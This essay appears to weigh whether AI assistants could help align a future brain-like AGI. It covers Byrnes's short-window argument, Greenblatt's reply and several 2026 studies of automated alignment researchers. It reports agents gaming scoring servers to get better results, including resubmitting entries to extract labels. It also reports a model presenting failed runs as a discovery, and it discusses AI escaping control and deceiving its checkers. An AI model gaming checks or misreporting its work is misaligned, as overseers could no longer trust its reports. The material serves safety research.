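Byrnes expects the new paradigm to be one obscure research area among many, with a few enthusiasts and perhaps some profitable uses in robotics, until it does something that clearly matters for AGI. Examples include helping with AI research, opening up a large new market or being visibly intelligent. He guesses that getting from that point to superintelligence will take 0 to 30 person-years of research. Fifteen people could do 30 person-years of research in two years. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which language models become superintelligent, has millions of person-years of work between the same two points.

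He guesses the gap will last two years at most in calendar time, and possibly no time at all. A single training run might pass both points in the same week. People might have even less time to correct the successor, since an AI could escape control before it was superintelligent.

He bases this on an analogy with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, with no human games to copy. It began by making random moves. Reaching the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but going from there to far beyond any human took very little more, because the same program just continued training. Language models, by contrast, quickly reached something like human-level knowledge by copying people, and Byrnes thinks improvement then becomes harder because there is nobody better to copy.

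A brain-like AGI would resemble AlphaZero. He argues that anything that could stop it from becoming superintelligent would also have stopped it from using language or doing useful intellectual work. He thinks the core of the brain's learning algorithm must be fairly simple, because it has to fit in the genome and because people invented both farming and rockets with the same brain design. Once people understood that core, they could search about 100,000 neuroscience papers for any remaining tricks.

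On this account, language models shorten the time between the first warning and superintelligence. A new paradigm will have trouble getting attention until it does something language models can't, and they can do a lot. As the assistants improve, the successor has to be closer to completion before people take it seriously. The bridge argument depends on better assistants, but they may also leave less time after the first warning.

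Byrnes also expects the successor to need very little computing power. He guesses that one gaming graphics card could train a human-level system from scratch, using a thousandth of the computation that developers used for language models in 2022. He thinks researchers would in practice use about ten data-centre chips and finish a training run in a couple of weeks. Tens of thousands of people and organisations could then afford to build superintelligence, and governments could hardly monitor them all.

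Developers could choose to go slowly, but he thinks this would work only if one group were far ahead and kept its algorithm secret, and that it would gain months at best. Secrecy would also limit how much assistants could help with alignment, because most people who had capable ones wouldn't know what to ask them to study. If the algorithm became public, others would race to develop it.

Ineffable's plans don't fit this picture very well. Adshead (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* that the company chose advanced data-centre chips to build what it calls "superlearners". Investors have also shown that a new paradigm can attract billions of dollars before it outperforms language models at anything important. Byrnes could answer that Ineffable hasn't found the right algorithm, but both facts are what one would expect if early versions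 are expensive and conspicuous.

### Why early versions of the successor couldn't do the work

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes argues against responding to a short window by using the successor's own early versions as alignment researchers. By the time such a system could make a real contribution to alignment research, he argues, it could easily invent superintelligence, because its developers would be nearly there already. The remaining capabilities work would be a few more improvements and some assembly, while alignment would still require people or machines to anticipate problems that nobody had met and to get difficult concepts right.

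So the same system could do both jobs, but it would finish the dangerous one much sooner. A cautious developer could use it for alignment, but any less cautious rival with a similar system would finish the dangerous job first. The developer also couldn't trust the results, because an unaligned system would at best try to impress the people checking its work, and people have often been impressed by alignment ideas that turned out to be wrong.

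Byrnes explicitly limits this argument to AI of the new kind. He favours getting help from language models but doubts that they will be good enough to matter much. If he is right about the successor, any help from AI has to come from a system that is already trustworthy and can't itself turn into the kind of AI people are worried about. Language models are the only candidates, so his case against relying on the successor makes the bridge more important, despite his doubts about how much it will help.

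### Greenblatt's reply

The most detailed objection came from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, in a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*. He thinks that even a completely different paradigm would appear first in weaker and more expensive versions, so his objection doesn't depend on language models reaching superintelligence. He expects somebody to use a huge cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

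He suggests that early brain-like systems might need a thousand times the computation a human brain performs in a lifetime to match top experts. The other commenter put one lifetime's computation at $200,000, so such a run would cost about $200 million, which a leading company could afford but a hobbyist couldn't. Making the algorithm a thousand times more efficient would then take time.

Greenblatt also thinks developers would mix imitation into the new paradigm. Engineers can train almost any system to imitate human text, even though brains may not learn the way language models do, and they would want to because it gives useful results sooner. The successor would then become useful at a lower level of capability and improve more gradually. LeWAM is a small example. It learns from recorded behaviour which actions are likely to work, then uses its predictions of the future to choose among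 them.

He also disputes the lesson from board games. Programs took many years to pass through the human range at chess and Go, and versions that relied on imitation and human rules of thumb played respectably along the way. For AlphaZero itself, he estimates that each tenfold increase in computation raised its strength by two to four standard deviations of human skill. If a skilled player is two standard deviations above the median and a strongly superhuman program is seven and a half above it, crossing the gap would take about 30 to 300 times more computation. In practice, he expects AI systems that match top humans to gain only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase. If that rate held over the whole gap, crossing it would take nearly 40,000 times more computation.

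How much time this gives depends on how much hardware the successor needs at first. If Byrnes is right that ten chips are enough, a company could rent 300 times as many and cross the gap in weeks. If Greenblatt is right that the first impressive version will fill a large data centre, even a thirtyfold increase could require years of building chips and power stations. The disagreement about board games therefore matters less than the one about how efficient the first recognisable version will be.

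AI can improve quickly once the right method is running. By Greenblatt's own figures, between hours 15 and 40 of a training run, a version of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, went from about the level of the thousandth-best human Go player to somewhat better than the best. He warns that comparisons within one run can make progress look faster than it is, and notes that the final version used a bigger network and trained for much longer.

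Byrnes answered that the weaker versions may well exist but won't seem impressive, because language models will already do everything they can do. He asked readers to imagine a woman who automatically repeated whatever she heard others say in the same situation, and he thinks this imitation would hinder her understanding more than it helped. He would expect a system that still relied partly on imitation to be no better than a language model. His claim about the short window concerns only what happens after a system surpasses language models. In a note added in July 2026, he argued that the long series of efficiency gains in language models came largely from their dependence on huge amounts of data and computation, a dependence that brain-like AGI wouldn't share.

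He also offered a different reading of the history of Go, in which language models correspond to the older Go programs and the new paradigm to AlphaGo. The older programs played quite well for years before AlphaGo appeared, and building AlphaGo took a large company with a lot of computing power. Greenblatt noted that, on this analogy, language models would automate a substantial share of human work before a new paradigm overtook them, and that overtaking them would take a year or two and a lot of money. That would be far better for the bridge argument than a superintelligence built in somebody's basement.

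Another commenter asked why the hard work should all come before the system looks impressive. Evolution improves brains in small steps, each of which has to be useful, so the commenter suggested that the brain's algorithm might combine twenty separate innovations. People might find a few of them, build a modest AGI, and need years to find the rest. A different reader gave the steam engine as a counterexample. Inventors developed it through a series of cruder machines that worked, but someone who copies a modern one part by part may have nothing that runs until the last part is in place.

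Byrnes's scenario is consistent, but it depends on four assumptions all being true: the core algorithm is simple, it needs little compute from the start, imitation adds nothing, and nobody recognises the weak versions. Greenblatt's view requires only one of these assumptions to be wrong by enough to add a year or two. A window of some months to a few years is therefore more likely than one of days, though nobody has evidence about the successor itself because it hasn't been built.

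The bridge argument can also hold if early brain-like systems are unimpressive. If weak versions exist for years with little attention, assistants can experiment on them during that time, provided somebody thinks it worthwhile. How soon people recognise a successor depends partly on how much effort they put into looking for one.

### What a window is worth

The amount of research done in the window is the window's length multiplied by how much the assistants speed up the work, so if there is no window, they contribute nothing, however good they are. Six months with a twentyfold speed-up would produce as much research as people would manage in ten years without assistants. With a twofold speed-up, it would produce one year's worth.

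The twentyfold figure is only an illustration, and a real speed-up would be uneven, because even fast assistants have to wait for training runs. If a share f of the work keeps its old pace and the rest goes s times faster, the overall speed-up is

1 / (f + (1 − f) / s)

If a tenth of the work stays at its old pace and the rest goes twenty times faster, the overall speedup is about 6.9 times. Even infinitely fast assistants couldn't raise it above 10.

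| Length of the window | Twofold speed-up | Twentyfold speed-up | Twentyfold, with a tenth of the work at its old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Six months | 1 year | 10 years | 3.4 years |
| Two years | 4 years | 40 years | 13.8 years |

A six-month window fits only thirteen two-week training runs in a row. Assistants could start hundreds at the same time, but they would have to wait for a run to finish before using its results to design the next.

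The assistants may also shorten the window, because the people developing the successor will use them too. Suppose developers would take six months on their own, and assistants make both their work and the alignment work twenty times faster. The window shrinks to about nine days, in which the assistants do six months' worth of alignment research, the same amount that would have been done without them. During the window, assistants put alignment further ahead only to the extent that they help it more than they help capabilities, or that developers hold back. Byrnes expects them to help capabilities more, since he thinks the last steps to superintelligence will be easy and the alignment work hard.

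A deliberate slowdown looks more valuable than Byrnes allows if researchers have very good assistants during it. He dismisses a slowdown because it would gain only months. But if assistants sped up alignment research twentyfold, three months would allow as much research as five years at the ordinary pace. If a tenth of the work still went at the old pace, three months would allow as much as nearly two years.

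### Why preparation escapes the limit

Work done before the successor is recognisable doesn't depend on the length of the window at all. Let P be the years of preparation, a the speed-up during them, and r the share of the results that turns out to apply to the successor. With W for the window and s for the overall speed-up within it, the total in years of ordinary research is

r × P × a + W × s

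If W is zero, the first term remains. Suppose assistants double the pace of research for five years, and only a third of the results apply because the successor differs somewhat from what people expected. That leaves 3.3 years of useful research, about as much as the six-month window yields in the last column of the table. People would have done half of it without assistants, so the assistants' contribution is a little under two years. This is modest, but it doesn't require a twentyfold speed-up or any warning.

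Byrnes agrees about the timing. He wants researchers to work on technical alignment and on procedures for testing a dangerous system in isolation before the new paradigm seems relevant, and ideally before it is useful for anything. He thinks this is possible because they can already study the brain.

A research group that starts early has to use worse assistants than those that will be available in a few years. If it waits, it will get more from each hour of the assistants' work, but it may run out of time. Early work on some tasks is also much less likely to be wasted than on others. A theory about one learning algorithm is useless if the successor uses a different one, but a procedure for isolating a continually learning system during testing, or a ranked list of the experiments to run first, would be useful for almost any of the designs that Sutton, Silver and LeCun are pursuing. If a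 team had time for only thirteen training runs in a row, spending the first two months deciding what to test would use up the time for four of them.

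## How good are assistants at alignment research today?

Anyone who starts preparing now for brain-like AI has to use the assistants of late 2026. These assistants can already outperform people on some alignment research problems, provided someone has first defined a score that measures success. Without a score they do noticeably worse, and they sometimes misinterpret their own results.

Research is a cycle of posing a problem, designing tests, running them and interpreting the results, which usually raise a new problem. For example, a team that wants a model to lie less first has to decide which sort of lying to worry about. It then designs tests by writing situations that might lead the model to lie, defining what counts as a lie, and choosing which remedies to try. If the model lies less in the tests, the team has to work out whether it became more honest or learned to recognise the test.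 An assistant could be excellent at running tests and still be little use to a team that had posed the wrong problem.

### Learning from an unreliable teacher

Jan Leike set out the idea of automating alignment research in 2022 and later helped try it at Anthropic, which makes Claude. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes how nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on an open problem called weak-to-strong supervision.

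In the future, people may have to train AI systems that understand some things better than they do, so their feedback will contain mistakes. The researchers imitated this problem with two small language models. A weak model with half a billion parameters labelled training examples, some of them wrongly, and a stronger model with four billion parameters learned from the labels. In the main task, the models had to predict which of two chat replies people preferred. The agents had to find a training method that made the stronger model perform better than the weak one.

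The researchers scored each method by the "performance gap recovered":

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is how well the strong model does when it learns from correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that reaches 75% has recovered three quarters of the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best result was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000.

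Each agent could write code, train models, share findings on a forum and send predictions to a server that returned a score. The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague direction, such as using tools for looking inside the model or giving some training data more weight. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on a few similar ideas and scored a little under three times the human result. Agents also did worse with a fixed workflow, because they started full training runs before testing their ideas in small experiments.

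Some of the successful methods were simple. One that scored 0.68 trained the student first on the half of the examples where the teacher was most confident, and then on all the examples at half the learning rate.

If the two people worked eight hours a day, they put in about 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total. They also tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. A larger human team might have done much better. But the agents cost only $22 an hour, so a laboratory with a problem like this has good reason to use them.

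The methods worked less well on other tasks and models. The best one scored 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the same experiment. The next best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's real training system, the gain was half a point, which could have been noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that their setup was at fault, since they tried only one simple way of reading the model's preferences. But they also found that the agents' ideas tended to exploit peculiarities of the particular models and data they were working with.

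The agents also cheated. On the math task, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and had the student pick that answer. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see which ones worked. Agents also found that they could learn a correct label by changing one prediction, resubmitting, and checking whether the score went up. The researchers hadn't predicted any of these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. The researchers disqualified the cheating entries they detected.

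Anthropic acknowledges that it chose a problem unusually well suited to automation. People had picked the question, prepared the data and defined the score before the agents started. Wen and colleagues expect this preparation to become the main bottleneck. Agents can easily produce and test ideas, but somebody has to design measures on which agents can improve their scores without cheating.

### Ten failures that already have benchmarks

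*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) applied a similar approach to ten known faults of language models, including deception, seeking power, making things up, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and vulnerability to jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to help with something harmful). All ten already had public benchmarks, which are standard tests with a rule for scoring the answers.

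For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They started from a shared survey of the literature. Each agent then proposed a training method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program tested the trained model on three to five benchmarks and calculated how much of the possible improvement it had achieved on each:

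share of the gap closed = (trained score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which is their product taken to the corresponding root. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third would score 43%, compared with an ordinary average of 63%. A method that made no progress on one benchmark would score zero, so agents had little to gain by fixing one benchmark and neglecting the others. The program also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

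The paper's first version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, reports that the best methods closed 96% of the gap for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) and 82% for deception, but only 26% for sycophancy. The improvements carried over to benchmarks the agents had never seen, to models up to 4.7 times larger, and to nearly all the tests with Petri, an automated audit in which an AI model acts out scenarios designed to provoke bad behaviour.

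For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. On jailbreaks, the agents closed 67% of the gap, while the best human idea closed 10%. On sycophancy, the figures were 26% and 12%. The results were closer on deception, where one human idea closed 68% of the gap.

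The test favoured the agents, because the human researchers never saw how their ideas performed and couldn't revise them. The agents tried roughly 150 methods per fault and kept the best, which also favours methods that scored well by chance. On three of the seven faults, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities, but some of those ideas might have needed only a small fix. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They suggest that people should choose the benchmarks, let agents search for promising methods, and then refine what the agents find.

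They also tested whether starting from a human researcher's idea helped the agents. The agents performed about as well in 30 runs with such an idea as in 30 runs without one.

The agents mostly followed the literature. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-flattering answers, building on work published in 2023. But an AI judge didn't rate the human ideas as more original. It gave the agents' winning methods novelty scores of 39 for sycophancy and 42 for power seeking, and the human ideas 36 and 41. When the researchers accepted only methods that the judge considered novel, the winners' novelty scores rose to 64 and 66, and these methods did at least as well on the benchmarks. In the Petri audit, the novel method was much better for power seeking but worse for sycophancy.

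One trial came closer to testing whether an assistant can help align something more capable than itself, as the bridge argument requires. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which is slightly more capable by one general index. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best had only about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit covering all ten faults. The released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. However, the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet was optimising for the same audit that produced the 65%.

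Cheating was rarer than in the April experiment. Monitors flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, mostly because an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

The researchers also list limits of their approach. There is no benchmark for a fault nobody has noticed. Some faults may appear only after an AI has worked on a task for days, which would make each experiment slow and expensive. The improvement might also disappear if developers later gave the model a lot of reinforcement learning on other tasks, which the researchers didn't test. The paper's new title, which refers to mitigating "well-characterized" alignment failures instead of "reliably" mitigating alignment failures, describes the result more accurately.

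### Choosing the next experiment

Trying 150 methods is practical when each takes half an hour, but a researcher has to choose more carefully when an experiment takes two weeks. AI researchers call the skill of choosing well research taste. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured the part of it that involves designing experiments and learning from their results.

They wrote eight open-ended AI research tasks, including choosing training data, predicting human preferences and making models resist hostile prompts. Some of this is alignment work, but most is general AI development. To separate judgement from programming skill, they had each model under test describe its experiments in words, and the same coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, always carried them out. Each attempt could use one data-centre chip for up to 40 hours.

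They recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, who worked through the same coding agent without using AI to design or interpret their experiments. The best human attempt on each task became the standard. A model's result is its compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = chip-hours the expert needed / chip-hours the model needed for the same score

If a model took 20 hours to reach a score that took the expert 40, it would get 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 2.3 across the tasks. The 95% interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because results varied enormously between tasks. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, and a human attempt cost $9,123.

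This kind of efficiency, which was measured on experiments done one after another, would be especially useful if the successor left people little time. Thirteen two-week training runs fit into a six-month window. If the multiplier held for such runs, which nobody has tested, an assistant could learn as much from those thirteen as a top expert would from thirty.

The multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of final results, regardless of the time taken, has doubled only every 14.6 months. Models' speed at reaching an expert's result is improving much faster than their ability to surpass it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from the evaluation organisation METR, adds that such abilities are becoming harder to measure.

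Jaffe and Sherburn made their tasks easy to score, usually in under ten minutes. To see how much this mattered, they hid the scoring method for four tasks from two models, which then had to devise their own measures of progress. The multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and an older model's fell by a similar proportion. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts had been able to see their scores, so the models might compare better with people who couldn't see theirs.

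Unlike the models, the strongest human experts began by measuring how much the score varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it was less able to tell which improvements were real.

Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas in 540 of the models' chosen solutions and found no essential component that was new to the literature. The human experts' solutions had none either. Most solutions combined known techniques, so the tasks may not have required inventing anything.

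*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of whether agents can invent new methods. The research organisation Epoch AI asked agents to discover a training technique as good as one that people had recently published and the models had never seen. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, and their best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement. The test covered only one technique, but alignment researchers preparing for a new kind of AI would probably need to invent methods too.

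### Research without a running score

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work, including planning research projects, running pilot experiments, analysing data and drafting short articles. It judges the models by the standard it applies to its employees. These tasks are about trends in AI, not alignment, but alignment research involves much of the same work.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reported in November that none of six recent models met the standard on any task. On average, GPT-6.2 Astra satisfied 65% of the requirements and Claude Fable 5.2 satisfied 82%. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre, but in the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

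Models that score 82% may have met the easier requirements, so they aren't necessarily 82% of the way to replacing a researcher. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) made this point in *We tried to automate Epoch* about an October round in which the best models met 65% of the requirements. Every output in that round would have needed revision or rejection if an employee had submitted it. The models were better at coding and data analysis than at tasks requiring judgement. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into runnable experiments.

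One mistake from that round would be serious in alignment research. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models' abilities. An assistant that made the same mistake while testing a brain-like AGI for dishonesty might report that the system told no lies in a fifth of the cases, when the output limit had kept it from answering.

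Models rely on their first attempts at Epoch's research tasks, while Anthropic's agents tried 150 methods per fault. A likely explanation is that Anthropic's agents worked in a loop that scored each attempt and sent them back to try again, so they moved on from ideas that scored poorly. On Epoch's tasks, a model had to notice for itself that its first attempt wasn't good enough.

### Which parts of the cycle people still do

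The best results all come from problems where a program can score the answer quickly. They also concern language models and other familiar systems, which researchers have described in thousands of papers, and the agents used that literature. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey of earlier work from a run on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, though they tried each version only once.

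| Work | Posing the problem | Designing tests | Running them | Interpreting results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong supervision | People | People defined the score, agents chose the experiments | Agents | Agents during the search, people afterwards |
| Ten known faults | People | People chose the benchmarks, agents chose the training methods | Agents | Mainly automatic scoring |
| TasteVal | People | People defined the score, the model chose the experiments | A separate coding agent | The model, to choose its next experiment |
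| Epoch AI's own work | Models suggested research directions | Models | Models | Models, with people grading the result |

The models did some of the work in all four parts only in Epoch's tasks, which weren't about alignment. In both of Anthropic's experiments, people decided what to study and what would count as success. So there is no good evidence yet on whether assistants can notice a danger that nobody has named, decide which of several dangers deserves the most work, or tell when a benchmark has stopped measuring what people care about. A separate benchmark, TASTE, tests a small part of this by having models choose between research proposals.

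People could keep posing problems, designing measures and judging results themselves and still gain a lot, but their pace would then limit the whole project. Suppose those tasks take three tenths of the time, and assistants do everything else twenty times faster. The project would go only about three times faster, so six months would yield a year and a half of ordinary research, instead of the ten years it would yield if all the work went twenty times faster.

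## Would the assistants' skill hold on an architecture nobody has studied?

Unlike the language models that assistants study today, a brain-like successor would have almost no research literature when it first appeared. Much of the assistants' skill would probably carry over, since a lot of the preparation uses familiar material such as small reinforcement learners and published neuroscience. It is doubtful whether their skill would extend to work that requires inventing new concepts and then building on them for months.

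### Why Byrnes expects them to struggle

Byrnes thinks most of a language model's knowledge is in its weights, which stop changing when training ends. Any new information after that has to fit into its context window, the text it can process at once. He told Liron Shapira that a model breaks down when new ideas build on other new ideas and all of them exist only in the context.

If he spent a year inventing a strange programming language and published nothing about it, he guesses that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code would be worse at using it than he was. He also imagines millions of language models sealed in a box for thousands of years, with a virtual world to explore but no new training data. Humanity started in a similar position and invented science and a global economy, but he doubts the models would keep adding to their knowledge in that way.

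He concedes more to the models in his mathematical example. He accepts that one might come up with schemes, a central concept of modern geometry, if existing knowledge had already brought it close to the idea. But he doesn't think it could then play with the concept for months and develop a field from it. He sees the same ability in everyday life, as when someone packs enough bags of groceries to get a feel for what goes where.

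In the discussion under his March 2026 post, *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, he explains the mechanism with a thought experiment. A language model is trained on text that contains no linear algebra, then given linear algebra textbooks in its context. He predicts that it could not answer tricky questions that go beyond the books. A sentence about eigenvectors makes no sense to a reader who doesn't know what a matrix is. A human student would spend weeks on the basics, and her brain would change until the sentence became clear. The model's weights stay the same, so it has to make sense of all the textbooks each time it produces a token.

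Each of the network's layers uses the results of earlier ones, so the number of layers limits how many dependent steps the network can take per token. A commenter answered that the model can write notes. Every token it writes goes back in at the first layer, so a network with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens can take up to a million steps in sequence. It could learn to write explanations that its early layers can easily use. Byrnes replied that the notes only add to the textbook, and that the model must read them anew every time. The commenter agreed that current models would fail the linear algebra test but thought that further training might produce ones that passed.

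On this view, language models would remain what *Foom & Doom 1* calls a "mundane productivity enhancer", like code editors and search engines.

### A model from before computers

Nobody has run the linear algebra experiment, but a model called talkie makes a similar one possible. Its developers trained it on about 260 billion tokens of English text, all from before 1931. According to talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, they also trained a modern counterpart with the same design and amount of computation so that researchers can compare the two.

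*Introducing talkie* describes a test in which the vintage models had to write Python, a language invented decades after their training text ends. They saw a few Python functions as examples and got 100 tries at each problem. In one success, talkie had to decode a simple cipher that shifts letters along the alphabet, and it did so by changing an addition to a subtraction. Its developers took this as a sign that it had a basic grasp of inverse functions, according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*.

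This is some learning from context alone, but making a one-character change to a pattern is much easier than developing a field. The model is also tiny by current standards. A much larger vintage model that learned programming from textbooks and then designed its own algorithms would be strong evidence against Byrnes's view.

A model can also be trained solely to learn from context. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) trains a model on sequences that each come from a different artificial language, which a small random program generates. The model never sees the program, so it can predict the next token only by working out the language's rules from the text so far. In effect, it starts with many possible languages and gives more weight to those that fit the text. Byrnes answers this kind of argument by saying that such inference can find only possibilities the model can represent, and he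 thinks a truly new field lies far outside them. The artificial languages all come from one family that the researchers defined, so they don't test that claim.

### Strange programming languages

Several experiments resemble Byrnes's private language. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five leading models on 80 standard programming problems in languages invented mostly as jokes or puzzles. Brainfuck programs use eight symbols to move along a strip of memory and change it. Whitespace programs consist of spaces, tabs and line breaks, and Shakespeare programs look like plays. GitHub lists about 340 times as many projects for Python as for Brainfuck, and over 60,000 times as many as for Shakespeare.

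The best models solved every problem in Python. In the strange languages, none solved more than about 11%, even with the full documentation and up to five rounds of error messages. Adding three worked examples raised the average by less than a percentage point.

A few months later, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) reported very different results in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*. They gave models the same problems in four of the languages, but let them work as agents. An agent could keep files, run its code any number of times, and submit up to three answers per problem. It went through all 80 problems in one session, so it could reuse what it had built. The table shows the percentage that GPT-5.4 solved at its highest reasoning setting.

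| Language | One attempt, with documentation | Up to five rounds of feedback | Working as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2.5 | 6.2 | 98.8 |
| Befunge-98 | 2.5 | 11.2 | 100 |
| Whitespace | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Shakespeare | 2.5 | 2.5 | 100 |

The strongest agents often avoided writing the strange language directly. On one Brainfuck problem, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a program by hand and failed. It then wrote a Python program that generated Brainfuck code about thirteen times as long, and that code passed every test. In Python it could name each memory cell and reuse pieces that worked. When the researchers banned this method, Opus solved 27 Brainfuck problems instead of 64, and GPT-5.4 solved 29 instead of 79.

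This result gives evidence to both sides. The agents mastered languages they had rarely seen, without being told how. But they did it by relying on a language they knew well, and the problems, such as sorting numbers, were completely familiar. Byrnes's imaginary language is built on a year's worth of unfamiliar ideas, so translating it into Python might be the hard part.

An assistant studying a successor could use the same method. If it can write ordinary programs that simulate a strange learning algorithm, vary its parts and measure what happens, it doesn't have to understand the algorithm directly. This works for anything a program can compute, but it helps less with deciding what to measure.

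Sharma and colleagues also tried passing the strong agents' knowledge to weaker ones. Written advice made almost no difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems with or without it. Given a small library of working code that contained no solutions, Sonnet solved 64. The weakest Claude model hardly improved with either. So people preparing assistants for a successor should perhaps leave them tested simulators and measuring tools as well as essays. A working function also avoids some of the difficulty Byrnes raises about notes, because a model can use it without reconstructing the idea behind it.

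Two other experiments show how much depends on documentation. *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation* (2026) tested models on FORM, a language for long symbolic calculations in physics. Without documentation, no model wrote a valid program on a test that relied on the language's own idioms. On problems closer to general programming, the best model completed 47%. In *Bridging the Knowledge Void* (2026), an agent learned the programming language Cangjie by exploring it and checking its guesses, and did better than models that had received extra training on Cangjie. But the method assumes well-organised documentation and informative feedback when code fails.

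The first team to build a brain-like AI would have running code and could give assistants plenty of feedback. But it would have little documentation, and much of that might be wrong, so the assistants would have to write their own as they worked.

### Getting new knowledge into the weights

Continual learning is a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* points out that most current AI systems lack this ability. If a user explains something to a language model in one conversation, the model will not remember it in the next unless someone has added a separate memory.

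One reader of the *Doom Debates* transcript argued that this matters less than Byrnes thinks. Humanity's knowledge grew over thousands of years because each generation taught the next, and language models can do that too. A million copies of one model could each gather a week of experience, and developers could train the next model on the results.

Byrnes doubts that training a model on its own conclusions would work for long. Some of those conclusions will be wrong, and training stores the errors in the model's weights. The model is then confident in them and makes further errors, so it becomes less intelligent over time. Another reader replied that this danger applies mainly to output that nobody has checked. If the models run experiments, people review the results, and the models train only on what survives review, errors needn't accumulate in the same way.

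The second reader's version is the relevant one for the bridge argument. The assistants need to make a few years' progress on one subject, with people and experiments to correct them, rather than invent a civilisation in isolation. Developers could also train each new model on everything written so far about brain-like AI, so research that existed only in one assistant's context this year could be in the next one's weights. This is another reason to publish work on the successor's alignment early, especially clear explanations and worked examples. It would help much less if the successor became dangerous within a few months, because there might be no time to train another model.

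Faster methods may appear. A commenter on Byrnes's post pointed to Doc-to-LoRA, which Sakana presented in February 2026. It trains one network to read a document and immediately produce a small set of weight changes for another. Byrnes liked the idea but said it didn't amount to real continual learning. Another critic, who shares Byrnes's low opinion of learning from context alone, said that relying on this view had made their predictions worse. They now lean towards betting that fairly small changes, such as occasional retraining on a model's own reasoning, will be enough.

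According to Byrnes, the training that would make assistants able to study brain-like AI would also turn them into something like it. He told Shapira that "you can choose alignment or capabilities, but not both". A model working in a field that doesn't exist yet has no human examples to imitate, so training needs another way to determine which changes to its weights are improvements. He thinks the only rule that works is to keep whatever leads to good results, and that the model becomes more ruthless the longer this goes on.

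Byrnes allows that careful developers can make some progress by adding a little of this kind of training. One of the most useful things alignment researchers could learn from language models is therefore how much they can add before the assistants stop being trustworthy. The answer would matter even if Byrnes is wrong about how quickly the assistants become ruthless.

### What the proofs of 2026 add

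In 2025 Byrnes explained why nobody had found the brain's core algorithm by comparing it to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Mathematicians had long wanted a proof, and there was a million-dollar prize for one, but it was hard to find, even though it might turn out to be elegant in hindsight.

An AI-assisted proof settled the hypothesis in November 2026, one of several such results that autumn. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (OpenAI, October 2026) describes how OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. Early in November, a startup's research system proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers, on the third day of a run. *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (Scott Aaronson, November 2026)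 reports that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it. In December, Anthropic published a five-page paper in which Claude settled the invariant subspace problem by constructing a counterexample.

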